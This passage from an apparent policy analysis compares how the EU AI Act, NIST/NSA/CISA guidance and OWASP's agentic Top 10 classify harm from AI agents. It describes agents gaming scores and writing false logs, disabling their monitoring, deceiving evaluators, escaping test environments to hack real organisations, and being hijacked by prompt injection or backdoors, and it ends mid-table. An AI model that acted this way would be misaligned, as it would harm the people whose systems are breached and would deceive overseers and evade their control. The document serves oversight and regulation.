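The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning", so whether a misaligned act counts as either is open to argument. Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. If malfunctioning means poor performance in this sense, an agent that empties a mailbox it was meant to keep in order has malfunctioned, whether it misread a request or gamed its score.

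An agent that achieves its intended purpose by harmful means is harder to classify. For example, an agent that balances an electricity grid might keep the supply stable by locking a neighbouring operator out of their shared controls. It has performed well by its provider's measure, so it arguably hasn't malfunctioned.

The word "incident" probably covers this case, since the legislators would have had no reason to include it alongside "malfunctioning" if it added nothing. The European Commission (2025) also wrote, in draft guidance on serious incidents, that incident monitoring under the Act seeks to align with the work of the OECD. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm from the development or use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction. On this reading, a misaligned act or deliberate misuse qualifies if it leads to one of the listed harms, and the provider does not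 need to work out the agent's goals before reporting it.

Such a rule makes sense because people can usually establish within days that a patient has died or a grid has failed, while finding the cause might take months. But the rule misses dangerous behaviour that people catch in time. If an agent tried to disable its monitoring and an engineer stopped it, the attempt would not count as a serious incident, even though it might be the most important thing the provider learned about the agent all year. Authorities may not hear about that agent until another copy of it has succeeded.

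A report to the authorities doesn't compensate anyone either, which is a matter for other laws such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

### Systemic risk and the size of the model

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 dealt only with systems. During negotiations, the EU's legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk". In EU law this means a risk specific to the most advanced models' capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. (The International AI Safety Report uses the phrase differently.)

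Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the experts who drafted the EU's detailed guidance expected the class to contain 5 to 15 providers at a time, while the threshold already captured about 33 models. One provider can have several models, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the threshold covered more than the drafters had intended. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Some US state laws on frontier developers also use a computing threshold.

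Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anybody has tested the model. But it is crude, since better methods may produce similar abilities with less computing. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says that such factors can be decisive. This is the most direct way that a model's suitability for agents affects its legal category.

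Even so, the criterion is slightly awkward, because whoever builds the agent chooses the model's tools. A start-up can connect a modest model to a company's bank account and servers, and the model's provider may never know.

Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is closer to the categories that safety researchers use than any of the Act's articles. It takes its wording on misuse, control and alignment almost unchanged from the Bletchley Declaration. It also mentions tool use and models that copy themselves. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so the distinction between misuse and misalignment appears in the Act mainly as background.

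Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The article doesn't say which risks to test for or how.

### The Code of Practice and loss of control

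Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, according to Soder and Prović. The Code is voluntary, but companies that choose another way to show compliance may face closer scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signing doesn't give a company legal immunity. The European Parliament's briefing says that only formal European standards create a presumption that a company has complied, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

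A company that follows the Code's safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks. For each model, it identifies possible systemic risks, gathers evidence about them through tests and other research, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. It then decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for such models.

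Companies have to look for systemic risks of any kind, but they must always assess four:

| Specified risk | What the company has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to produce |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
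| Cyber offence | Whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could enable the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, among large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Three of these risks are mostly about what people might do with a model's help, which makes them close to misuse. Loss of control is the only one in which the model is the main concern. However, the list doesn't divide neatly by cause. An agent that launches a large cyberattack on its own initiative could fall under both cyber offence and loss of control. This overlap does no harm, because the company has to assess both risks anyway.

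The Code's definition of loss of control is broad, and unlike the International AI Safety Report's, it doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The word "reliably" means that people could lose control of a model they can still stop some of the time. The word "modify" means that the definition would also cover a model that behaves well while its developer retrains it and then returns to its old behaviour. The developer could still switch the model off at any time but could no longer reliably change it. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources of such risks.

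To find these risks, companies consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and the conditions of its use, such as its tools and the amount of human oversight. These three factors are much the same as the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests. They also include hallucination, bias and unreliable performance, so the Code lists the causes of pure malfunctions alongside misalignment. Both matter only insofar as they could contribute to a systemic risk.

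For the four specified risks, companies must define their limits in terms of a model's capabilities (what it can do), and may add its propensities (what it tends to do). A practical reason for this is that a test can show fairly clearly whether a model can copy itself to a new server, but it is much harder to show that the model will never try to, especially if it can recognise tests. The Code does instruct evaluators to guard against models that deceive them or hide their abilities.

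Limits based on capabilities are cautious when few models are dangerous, because they treat every capable model as a possible threat. They become less informative as capabilities spread. If all the leading models can evade oversight, these limits no longer distinguish between them, and a company needs to know which models are inclined to do it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the limits should now give more weight to propensities than the Code's drafters gave them.

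The European Commission points out that several other parts of the Code concern agents. Companies have to consider a model's capacity for long-term planning and autonomous operation. Evaluators should test a model with the kind of software and tools it will have in actual use, because a model that seems harmless in a chat window may behave differently with access to a command line. Suggested safeguards include ways to identify agents and special protocols for communication between them.

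### Reporting incidents that involve a model

The Code uses the same reporting deadlines as Article 73, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms. It also gives companies 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model, a case that Article 3(49) does not list. This includes a breach in which the model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

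This addition matters because the Code has no separate category for loss-of-control incidents. Companies assess loss of control as a risk before and during a model's use, but if people actually lose control of a model, the duty to report still depends on consequences such as a death or a security breach. If an agent ignored every command to stop for a week but caused no serious damage or security breach, that would be a clear warning about the model, but it would not obviously count as a serious incident. The company would probably have to revise its risk assessment and explain the change to the AI Office, which is slower than reporting an incident.

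The report covers the cause of the incident. Companies describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An investigator would need roughly this information to tell hijacking from misalignment. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

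### What applies in December 2026

Many of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under the original Act, those for the uses in Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The EU postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes in detail. The main dates are now:

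| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the ban on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models (models already on the market have until 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the rules for models, and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
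| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Article 73's duty to report serious incidents has formally applied since August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it with other provisions. But the duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so on the most natural reading the duty does not yet bind anyone.

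The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Many agents could lose this exemption quickly because providers update them so often, but the Commission will need to explain whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. It would be strange if it didn't, since a new model can change everything the agent does.

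The guidance is also unfinished. The Commission consulted on its draft serious-incident guidance in September 2025 and had not published a final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The draft does not cover incidents involving models with systemic risk, for which the Commission issued a separate reporting template in November 2025. The guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft when their consultation closed in July 2026.

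Enforcement against the largest models began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

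In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the EU AI Office's response to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had asked both companies for information because the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

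Constantin (2026) also reports, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is the Act's definitions. Article 3's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke out during training and evaluation. The Act's general exemption for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but Article 3 defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which hardly describes an agent's unplanned access to another company's servers.

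The Commission could argue that the Act applies before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also took the view that a model's life begins with its main training run and that its provider's later versions belong to the same model. If the agents ran on a version of a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the Act probably applies, but the case is much weaker if they ran on an entirely new model. The law would have a serious weakness if its rules on loss of control did not cover the period when a developer first discovers what a model can do.

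### Agents that fall outside both sets of duties

The most common criticism of this structure is that an agent can fall outside both the strict rules for systems and the strict rules for models. The mailbox agent, for example, isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list handling customer email. If the start-up built it on a model below the computing threshold, and the Commission hasn't designated that model, no provider has to assess systemic risks. The agent might still have permission to delete records, send payments and read confidential files. If it empties the mailbox, the Act doesn't require anyone to report this, whatever the cause.

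The gap is narrower for an agent built on one of the largest models. The model's provider must consider agents in its risk assessment, and every customer gets the model with the provider's safeguards. But these measures address only systemic risks, which don't include the loss of one company's email. The start-up doesn't take on the model provider's duties merely by adding tools and instructions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, far more than a typical agent builder would need.

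The European Commission answers that the existing definitions already cover agents and that some rules apply whatever their risk level. An agent that deals with people must make clear that it is an AI. The ban on harmful manipulation applies to every system, and covers techniques that aim to seriously distort people's behaviour or have that effect. A misaligned agent that deceived people into harmful decisions could therefore come under the ban even if nobody intended the deception. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, change the computing threshold and designate smaller models. It calls its views on agents preliminary and has sought outside help to evaluate agents' safety and security.

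Most of these powers depend on the Commission noticing a problem, and it receives no incident reports about an agent that falls outside both sets of duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission concluded in its first annual review, in May 2026, that Annex III needed no immediate changes, but this was before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office presented a survey of recent incidents and capabilities to the Act's advisory forum, so the next review may have more to consider.

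There is a reasonable case for leaving most agents free of special duties, as the EU deliberately did with most AI systems. A mailbox agent that deletes some newsletters doesn't need the same controls as a system that decides who gets a job. But a list of uses is a better guide to risk for a product that does one thing than for an agent, whose potential for harm depends largely on its permissions. An agent with access to a company's payments and servers can do a great deal of damage in an unlisted use. A better test would include what an agent can do without approval. Annex XIII of the Act already has a version of this test, which refers to autonomy and tools, but it applies only to models.

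The Digital Omnibus added an annex to the Act that mentions agents. The annex lists codes for the types of system that an outside certification body is competent to assess, and the last code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This code helps authorities decide which bodies may certify an agent that is already high-risk, but it doesn't affect whether an agent is high-risk.

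## NIST: from trustworthy systems to incidents caused by uninstructed agents

NIST has published voluntary guidance on AI, whereas the EU can fine companies that break the AI Act. NIST has changed how it sorts harm. In 2023, it described the qualities of a trustworthy system and gave misalignment no category of its own. In January 2026, it listed misaligned objectives among the security risks of agents. By October, it had joined the NSA and CISA in defining control incidents, in which an agent acts without instructions.

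### Seven qualities and four functions

NIST wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) because Congress instructed it to in a 2020 law. The framework is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that build or use AI. It defines risk in the conventional way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

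The framework has no list of causes like malfunction and misuse. It has seven characteristics of a trustworthy system instead.

| Characteristic | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so without failure |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists unauthorised access and use, and recovers from unexpected events |
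| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It limits intrusion and observation, and respects people's control over facts about themselves |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers have looked for discrimination and other harmful bias, and reduced it |

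An organisation that used this list to classify the emptied mailbox would ask which quality the agent lacked. The agent that misread a request was unreliable, and the agent that obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction was insecure. The case of the employee with a grudge falls under resilience, which NIST says also covers abuse and misuse of a model. The agent that gamed its score was unreliable by the company's standards, and it lacked transparency because it wrote a false log.

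This description works, but it leaves out what is unusual about the gamed score, which is that it can make the agent appear valid. NIST, following an international standard, treats validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a particular use. An agent that has learned to satisfy its score can supply plenty of such evidence, because its results look excellent. NIST did warn that measurements of risk can be oversimplified or gamed, but it was making a general point about choosing metrics, not about what a system might learn to do.

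The passage on safety comes closest to the later concern with control. In it, NIST recommends being able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its intended or expected function. This advice is sound whatever causes the departure. The EU's Code of Practice later used similar verbs to define loss of control.

The framework's other half consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To govern the mailbox agent, the company would decide who is responsible for it and have senior executives take responsibility for decisions about its risks. To map the risks, it would write down the agent's purpose and limits, who will oversee it and whom it might harm, and then make a first decision about whether to go ahead. It would measure those risks by testing the agent in conditions close to real use and monitoring it afterwards, and manage them by acting on the results.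 Companies can choose the parts that suit them, as NIST doesn't intend the functions to be a checklist.

A company that did all this carefully might well catch a misaligned agent. While mapping the risks, someone could notice that a score based on remaining messages rewards deleting them. But much of the process depends on noticing bad results, which is harder when the agent conceals them.

In 2024, NIST supplemented the framework with the Generative AI Profile, which applies it to systems that generate text, images and other content. The web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those cuts would affect the governance function, which has a category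 on workforce diversity, but would not address agents. NIST had already planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, so the revision could go further than the White House asked.

### Misalignment becomes a security risk

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked developers, users and security researchers how to make agents secure. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, and so excludes ordinary chatbots. It also excludes comments on misusing agents for cyberattacks, since NIST has separate guidelines on misuse.

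Some of an agent's weaknesses are common to all software, such as a faulty login system. The request concentrates on risks that come from the model inside the agent, which NIST divides into three classes:

- attacks by an adversary, who may corrupt the data used to train the model or plant instructions in material that the agent reads at work
- models with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody built in deliberately, such as deleting every message when a certain phrase appears
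- uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by gaming a specification or pursuing misaligned objectives

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (only people entitled to information can see it), integrity (the information stays accurate) and availability (those people can get it when they need it). The agent that gamed its score made the messages unavailable by deleting them and damaged the integrity of the company's records by writing a false log. It would also have breached confidentiality if it had forwarded customers' letters to an outside address.

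In the 2023 framework, a secure system was one that kept these three properties by preventing unauthorised access and use. That definition fits intruders better than agents that cause harm with access they were given. The mailbox agent had permission to open the mailbox and delete messages, so it gained no unauthorised access. With its class for uncompromised models, NIST dropped the assumption that a security threat needs an intruder and accepted that an agent can be the threat even if nobody has tampered with it.

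Looking at misalignment this way is practical because security teams already have methods for dealing with insiders, and those methods don't depend on knowing what an insider wants. NIST mentions two that organisations have begun to apply to agents. "Least privilege" means giving each user or program only the access it needs, and "zero trust" means checking every request, even one from inside the network. A mailbox agent that can archive messages but not erase them is safer whether it is confused, hijacked or misaligned. NIST also asked about requiring approval for consequential actions and about ways to undo unwanted ones. Undoing them matters because an agent can finish the damage before anybody reads its log.

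Security measures limit what a misaligned agent can do, but they don't change its goals. Until the developer corrects the scoring, each customer has to protect its mailbox with its own restrictions. The traditional aims of security also leave out some harms. Suppose the agent had been scored on customer satisfaction and had raised its score by promising refunds that the company never offered. The company's data would still be private, accurate and available, but the company would owe its customers money or an apology.

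NIST's wording is also broader than its two examples, which both concern specification or goals. Read literally, it covers any agent that threatens information without an attacker's involvement, so it includes pure malfunctions. For example, an agent that misreads a request and deletes everything threatens availability just as much as one that games its score, and nobody has compromised its model either.

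### What the responses settled

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about them are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on putting security into practice, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

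Some responses came from outside the security industry. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) welcomed the plan for security guidelines on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI.

There is agreement that the old principles need adapting, but how much has to change is still an open question. One approach is to extend existing standards. Companies already have staff who know them, and many of the same controls work against both attackers and misaligned agents. With separate standards for hijacked and misaligned agents, a company would also have to work out which kind it had before it could act.

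The case for treating an agent's behaviour separately is that security teams ordinarily look for an intruder or a flaw that could let one in. When an agent misbehaves without an attacker, they can search for days for an intruder who does not exist. The right fix may also be to retrain the model rather than to secure passwords or networks.

These positions are partly compatible. NIST and its partners drew on both in October by keeping the existing cybersecurity framework as the base for their advice and defining a separate type of incident for agents that act without instructions.

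### What counts as a control incident

The October guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

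The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Johnson describes this as the government's now-preferred term. NIST's centre, which sent out the January request as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. In the October documents, the term doesn't imply a system far more capable than any human, as "superintelligence" usually does elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI agent in almost the same words that NIST used for an AI agent in January, as a generative model with software that equips it with tools, and the mailbox agent would meet that definition. The agencies also say that their advice is mainly for people working with "highly capable" SI agents, a phrase that would be redundant if every SI agent were superhuman.

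A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure that people can oversee it.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. When an agent follows a prompt injection or acts on a planted backdoor, the agencies count its actions as instructed, even though the operator never wanted them. This definition separates hijacking from misalignment more clearly than the International AI Safety Report does.

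The wording refers to directing an action, not setting a goal. If an operator tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a test and the agent breaks into another company's servers to look for the answers, the break-in is uninstructed because the operator asked only for the score. Vague permission makes this less certain. An operator who tells an agent to succeed "at all costs", as researchers did in some laboratory experiments, has arguably authorised almost anything, and could argue that the result is therefore not a control incident.

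The definition also leaves out people who are neither operators nor adversaries. Suppose a customer emails the company asking it to delete every message about an old dispute, and the agent does so, breaking the company's rule on keeping records. The customer isn't the operator and has no hostile intent, so the deletion is uninstructed if the definition is read literally, even though the customer asked for it.

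Classifying an incident doesn't require establishing the agent's motive or examining the model's internal workings, so an agent's mistake and its deliberate scheming can lead to the same type of incident.

Human intentions still matter. If a developer accidentally rewards an agent for emptying mailboxes, the deletion is uninstructed, but if the developer trains the agent to do this as sabotage, the training creates a backdoor and the deletion is instructed. The agent might behave identically in both cases. Investigators therefore don't have to determine the agent's goals, but they may have to determine what people did. That is usually easier, since people leave emails, code and payment records. Ruling out an instruction hidden in the training data is harder.

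The limits that the agent breaks can be explicit or implicit. Including implicit limits is sensible, because no company will write down everything an agent mustn't do. It also stops a careless company from keeping events from counting as incidents simply by writing no rules. But people can dispute afterwards what the implicit limits were, and a company that would prefer not to report an event has an incentive to describe them as looser than they were.

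The word "significant" is at least as open to interpretation. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list common scores as future work. For now, two companies could see the same behaviour and disagree about whether it was an incident.

The definition doesn't require harm or an effect on anyone outside the organisation, which is a major difference from the EU's definition of a serious incident. An agent that disables its own monitoring during a test could cause a control incident even if an engineer restores the monitoring a minute later. The agencies add a category for near misses, where no control incident occurred but the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. If a network restriction had stopped the agent before it reached the monitoring software, the company could still learn from the attempt.

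A control incident can therefore be far less severe than loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it. An agent that makes one large unauthorised payment might cause a control incident even if its operator can switch it off at once. The low threshold suits a document about learning from incidents, but the similar names could mislead people into thinking that a company reporting ten control incidents in a year has lost control of its agents ten times in the Safety Report's sense.

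The agencies also distinguish a control incident, which has an AI system as its source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which has a system or information as its target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to. But a control incident can also involve an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission. This fixes a weakness in the January request. An agent that promised unauthorised refunds would have been hard to describe as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but it could easily have broken company policy.

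The definition has more than one version. In a press release four days after Johnson's report, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This wording would change which incidents count in some important cases. Hijacking would count, because the stranger's hidden instruction made the agent act outside its user's intent. An agent that broke its restrictions without affecting anything outside a test might not count, because it had no real-world impact. The joint document is a better guide because it covers both cases explicitly. An organisation that trained its staff from the press release could collect the wrong incidents.

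### The ten practices

The agencies arrange their advice in five stages, which broadly follow NIST's existing guidance on cybersecurity.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and put in place technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
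| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Much of the preparation is familiar security work. An organisation should give agents no more access than their tasks need, restrict their network use and keep them from communicating through unintended channels. It should also tell agents clearly what a task includes and where its limits are. Clear instructions reduce mistakes and make it easier to decide later whether an agent broke a rule.

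Other advice reflects what is new about agents. The agencies tell organisations to design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. A minor configuration error in ordinary software might go unnoticed for years because no attacker looks for it, but a capable agent that is stuck on a task may look for it within hours. The agencies also ask for drills and for a policy that sets out how the organisation will respond to particular scenarios.

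Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents, advice that conflicts with industry practice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models in tests, because the tests produce more data than people can read. The advice makes sense, since a monitor built on a similar model might share the agent's weaknesses, but people still couldn't read all the data. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring.

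The guidance also encourages companies to bring in independent auditors. Some critics say OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Security firms know how to reconstruct an intrusion but may have little experience judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, while specialists in AI evaluations may never have handled a live breach.

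Johnson writes that the agencies also want senior leaders to take a more personal role in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Restarting is probably the more important decision, because a company under commercial pressure will have reasons to resume before it understands what happened. If the agent was misaligned, repairing the container without examining the model leaves the source of the problem in place.

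All ten practices are voluntary, and they mainly concern training and evaluating agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they apply especially to models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. Testers often need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so testing is one of the more dangerous stages of a model's lifecycle. The focus on undeployed models complements EU law, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that misbehaves before its release.

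The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, but in its press release the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them, particularly those that protect military and national security systems. The company with the mailbox agent can easily follow some of the advice, such as restricting the agent's permissions and keeping its own records. But it can't examine how the developer trained the model, so it may know that a control incident happened without being able to find out why.

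### Attacks, misuse and malfunction

The definition leaves out hijacking and malicious orders, but NIST has been producing other guidance on them. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. It sorts attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The classification doesn't cover agents that nobody has attacked. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

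The January request listed both attacks and misaligned objectives as security risks. By November, one set of documents covered adversaries and another covered agents that act without instructions. This division helps specialists, who need different knowledge for each problem, but it is less convenient for someone who finds an empty mailbox and doesn't yet know which document applies.

NIST has also considered a wider range of incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It covers cyberattacks on AI systems, along with harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. These categories fit the four mailbox histories fairly well. The stranger's email was an attack, the employee's order was misuse, the misread request was a malfunction, and the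 gamed score led to unintended actions.

The correspondence isn't exact, because the misreading also led to actions that nobody intended. NIST doesn't define the terms in its short announcement or explain how malfunction differs from unintended actions. This matters little in a report on how organisations manage incidents, since they need to respond to every kind. It would matter more if NIST later recommended a different response to each.

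The plans for future work include updating NIST's main guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving how organisations collect evidence, and clarifying how a model's developers, deployers and users share responsibility. Responsibility may be the hardest of these to settle. In the mailbox example, the company has the agent's record of actions, the start-up that built the agent knows what software surrounds the model, and only the developer knows how the training scores worked. Any one of them could investigate carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because it lacks information the others have.

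### What outside victims can find out

If an agent breaks into an unrelated company, that company has to deal with the consequences of a test it never agreed to. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies did give victims some attention. One of the ten practices is coordinating with affected parties, and the agencies also say organisations should set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents and supply information. These measures could help a victim that already suspects an agent and knows whose it is, but many victims will know neither. They will see an intruder in their systems, and the intrusion may not reveal whether it was a criminal, an agent working for a criminal or an agent that had escaped from a test.

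The definition of a control incident can't help victims much, because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, and the evidence on that is usually inside the organisation that ran it. A victim can establish that it has suffered a cybersecurity incident but not that somebody else has had a control incident, so it relies on the operator to notice the escape, trace it and get in touch. If the researchers who suspect hundreds or thousands of undetected escapes are right, some operators have failed to notice them.

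An operator that notices an incident may still prefer to stay quiet, since telling the victim could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity. Voluntary guidance can do little about that, though some laws require frontier developers to report certain incidents to the authorities.

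## Agentic security guidance: sorting by the path to harm

Security teams have to protect a system before they know who or what will cause harm, so guidance for them sorts harm mainly by its path, meaning the part of the system through which it comes. Something may change an agent's goal, put false information in its memory or lead it to use a tool badly. The agent may have more permissions than it needs. Harm can also come through another agent, or through a person who trusts the agent too much.

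Each path suggests a place to block the harm. If false information reaches an agent through its memory, a company can check what the agent stores there without deciding in advance whether the false information will come from a criminal or from the agent's own mistake. In all four histories of the empty mailbox, the agent uses its permission to delete messages, so a company could block the harm by restricting that permission.

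### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web software. In December 2025, it released a similar list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The work took more than a year and involved over 100 contributors. The expert reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The list is voluntary and creates no reporting duties. Companies use it to plan defences and decide what to test.

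In the presentation *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), explains how each risk arises. The last column of this table shows whether the harm needs an attacker, based on those explanations.

| Entry | How the harm happens | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions in emails, files or other material change the agent's goal | Needed |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | With or without |
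| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent picks up passwords or access that it shouldn't have | With or without |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, model or other component | Needed |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | With or without |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Somebody plants false information that the agent later relies on | Needed |
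| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody fakes, alters or resends messages between agents | Needed |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through a chain of connected agents | With or without |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | With or without |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts against the people it works for | With or without |

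Some of these are close calls. For instance, Sotiropoulos's summary of ASI09 mentions attackers, but people can also trust a confident agent that is simply wrong. Either way, no entry covers only failures without an attacker. OWASP's contributors mostly work in security, and they seem to have started from what an attacker could do and then allowed for accidents.

The entry on tool misuse shows that the same harm can occur with or without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts requests such as "clean old items", and an attacker tricks the agent into treating valid records as old. The agent then deletes the records using a permission it legitimately holds. If the agent had misjudged what "old" meant on its own, it would have deleted the same records with the same tool. Requiring approval for large deletions would help in both cases.

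*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how often attackers are involved. It covers 487 publicly reported events from 2022 to 2026, mostly involving generative AI, and separates those in which somebody was harmed from those in which researchers only showed that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
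|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
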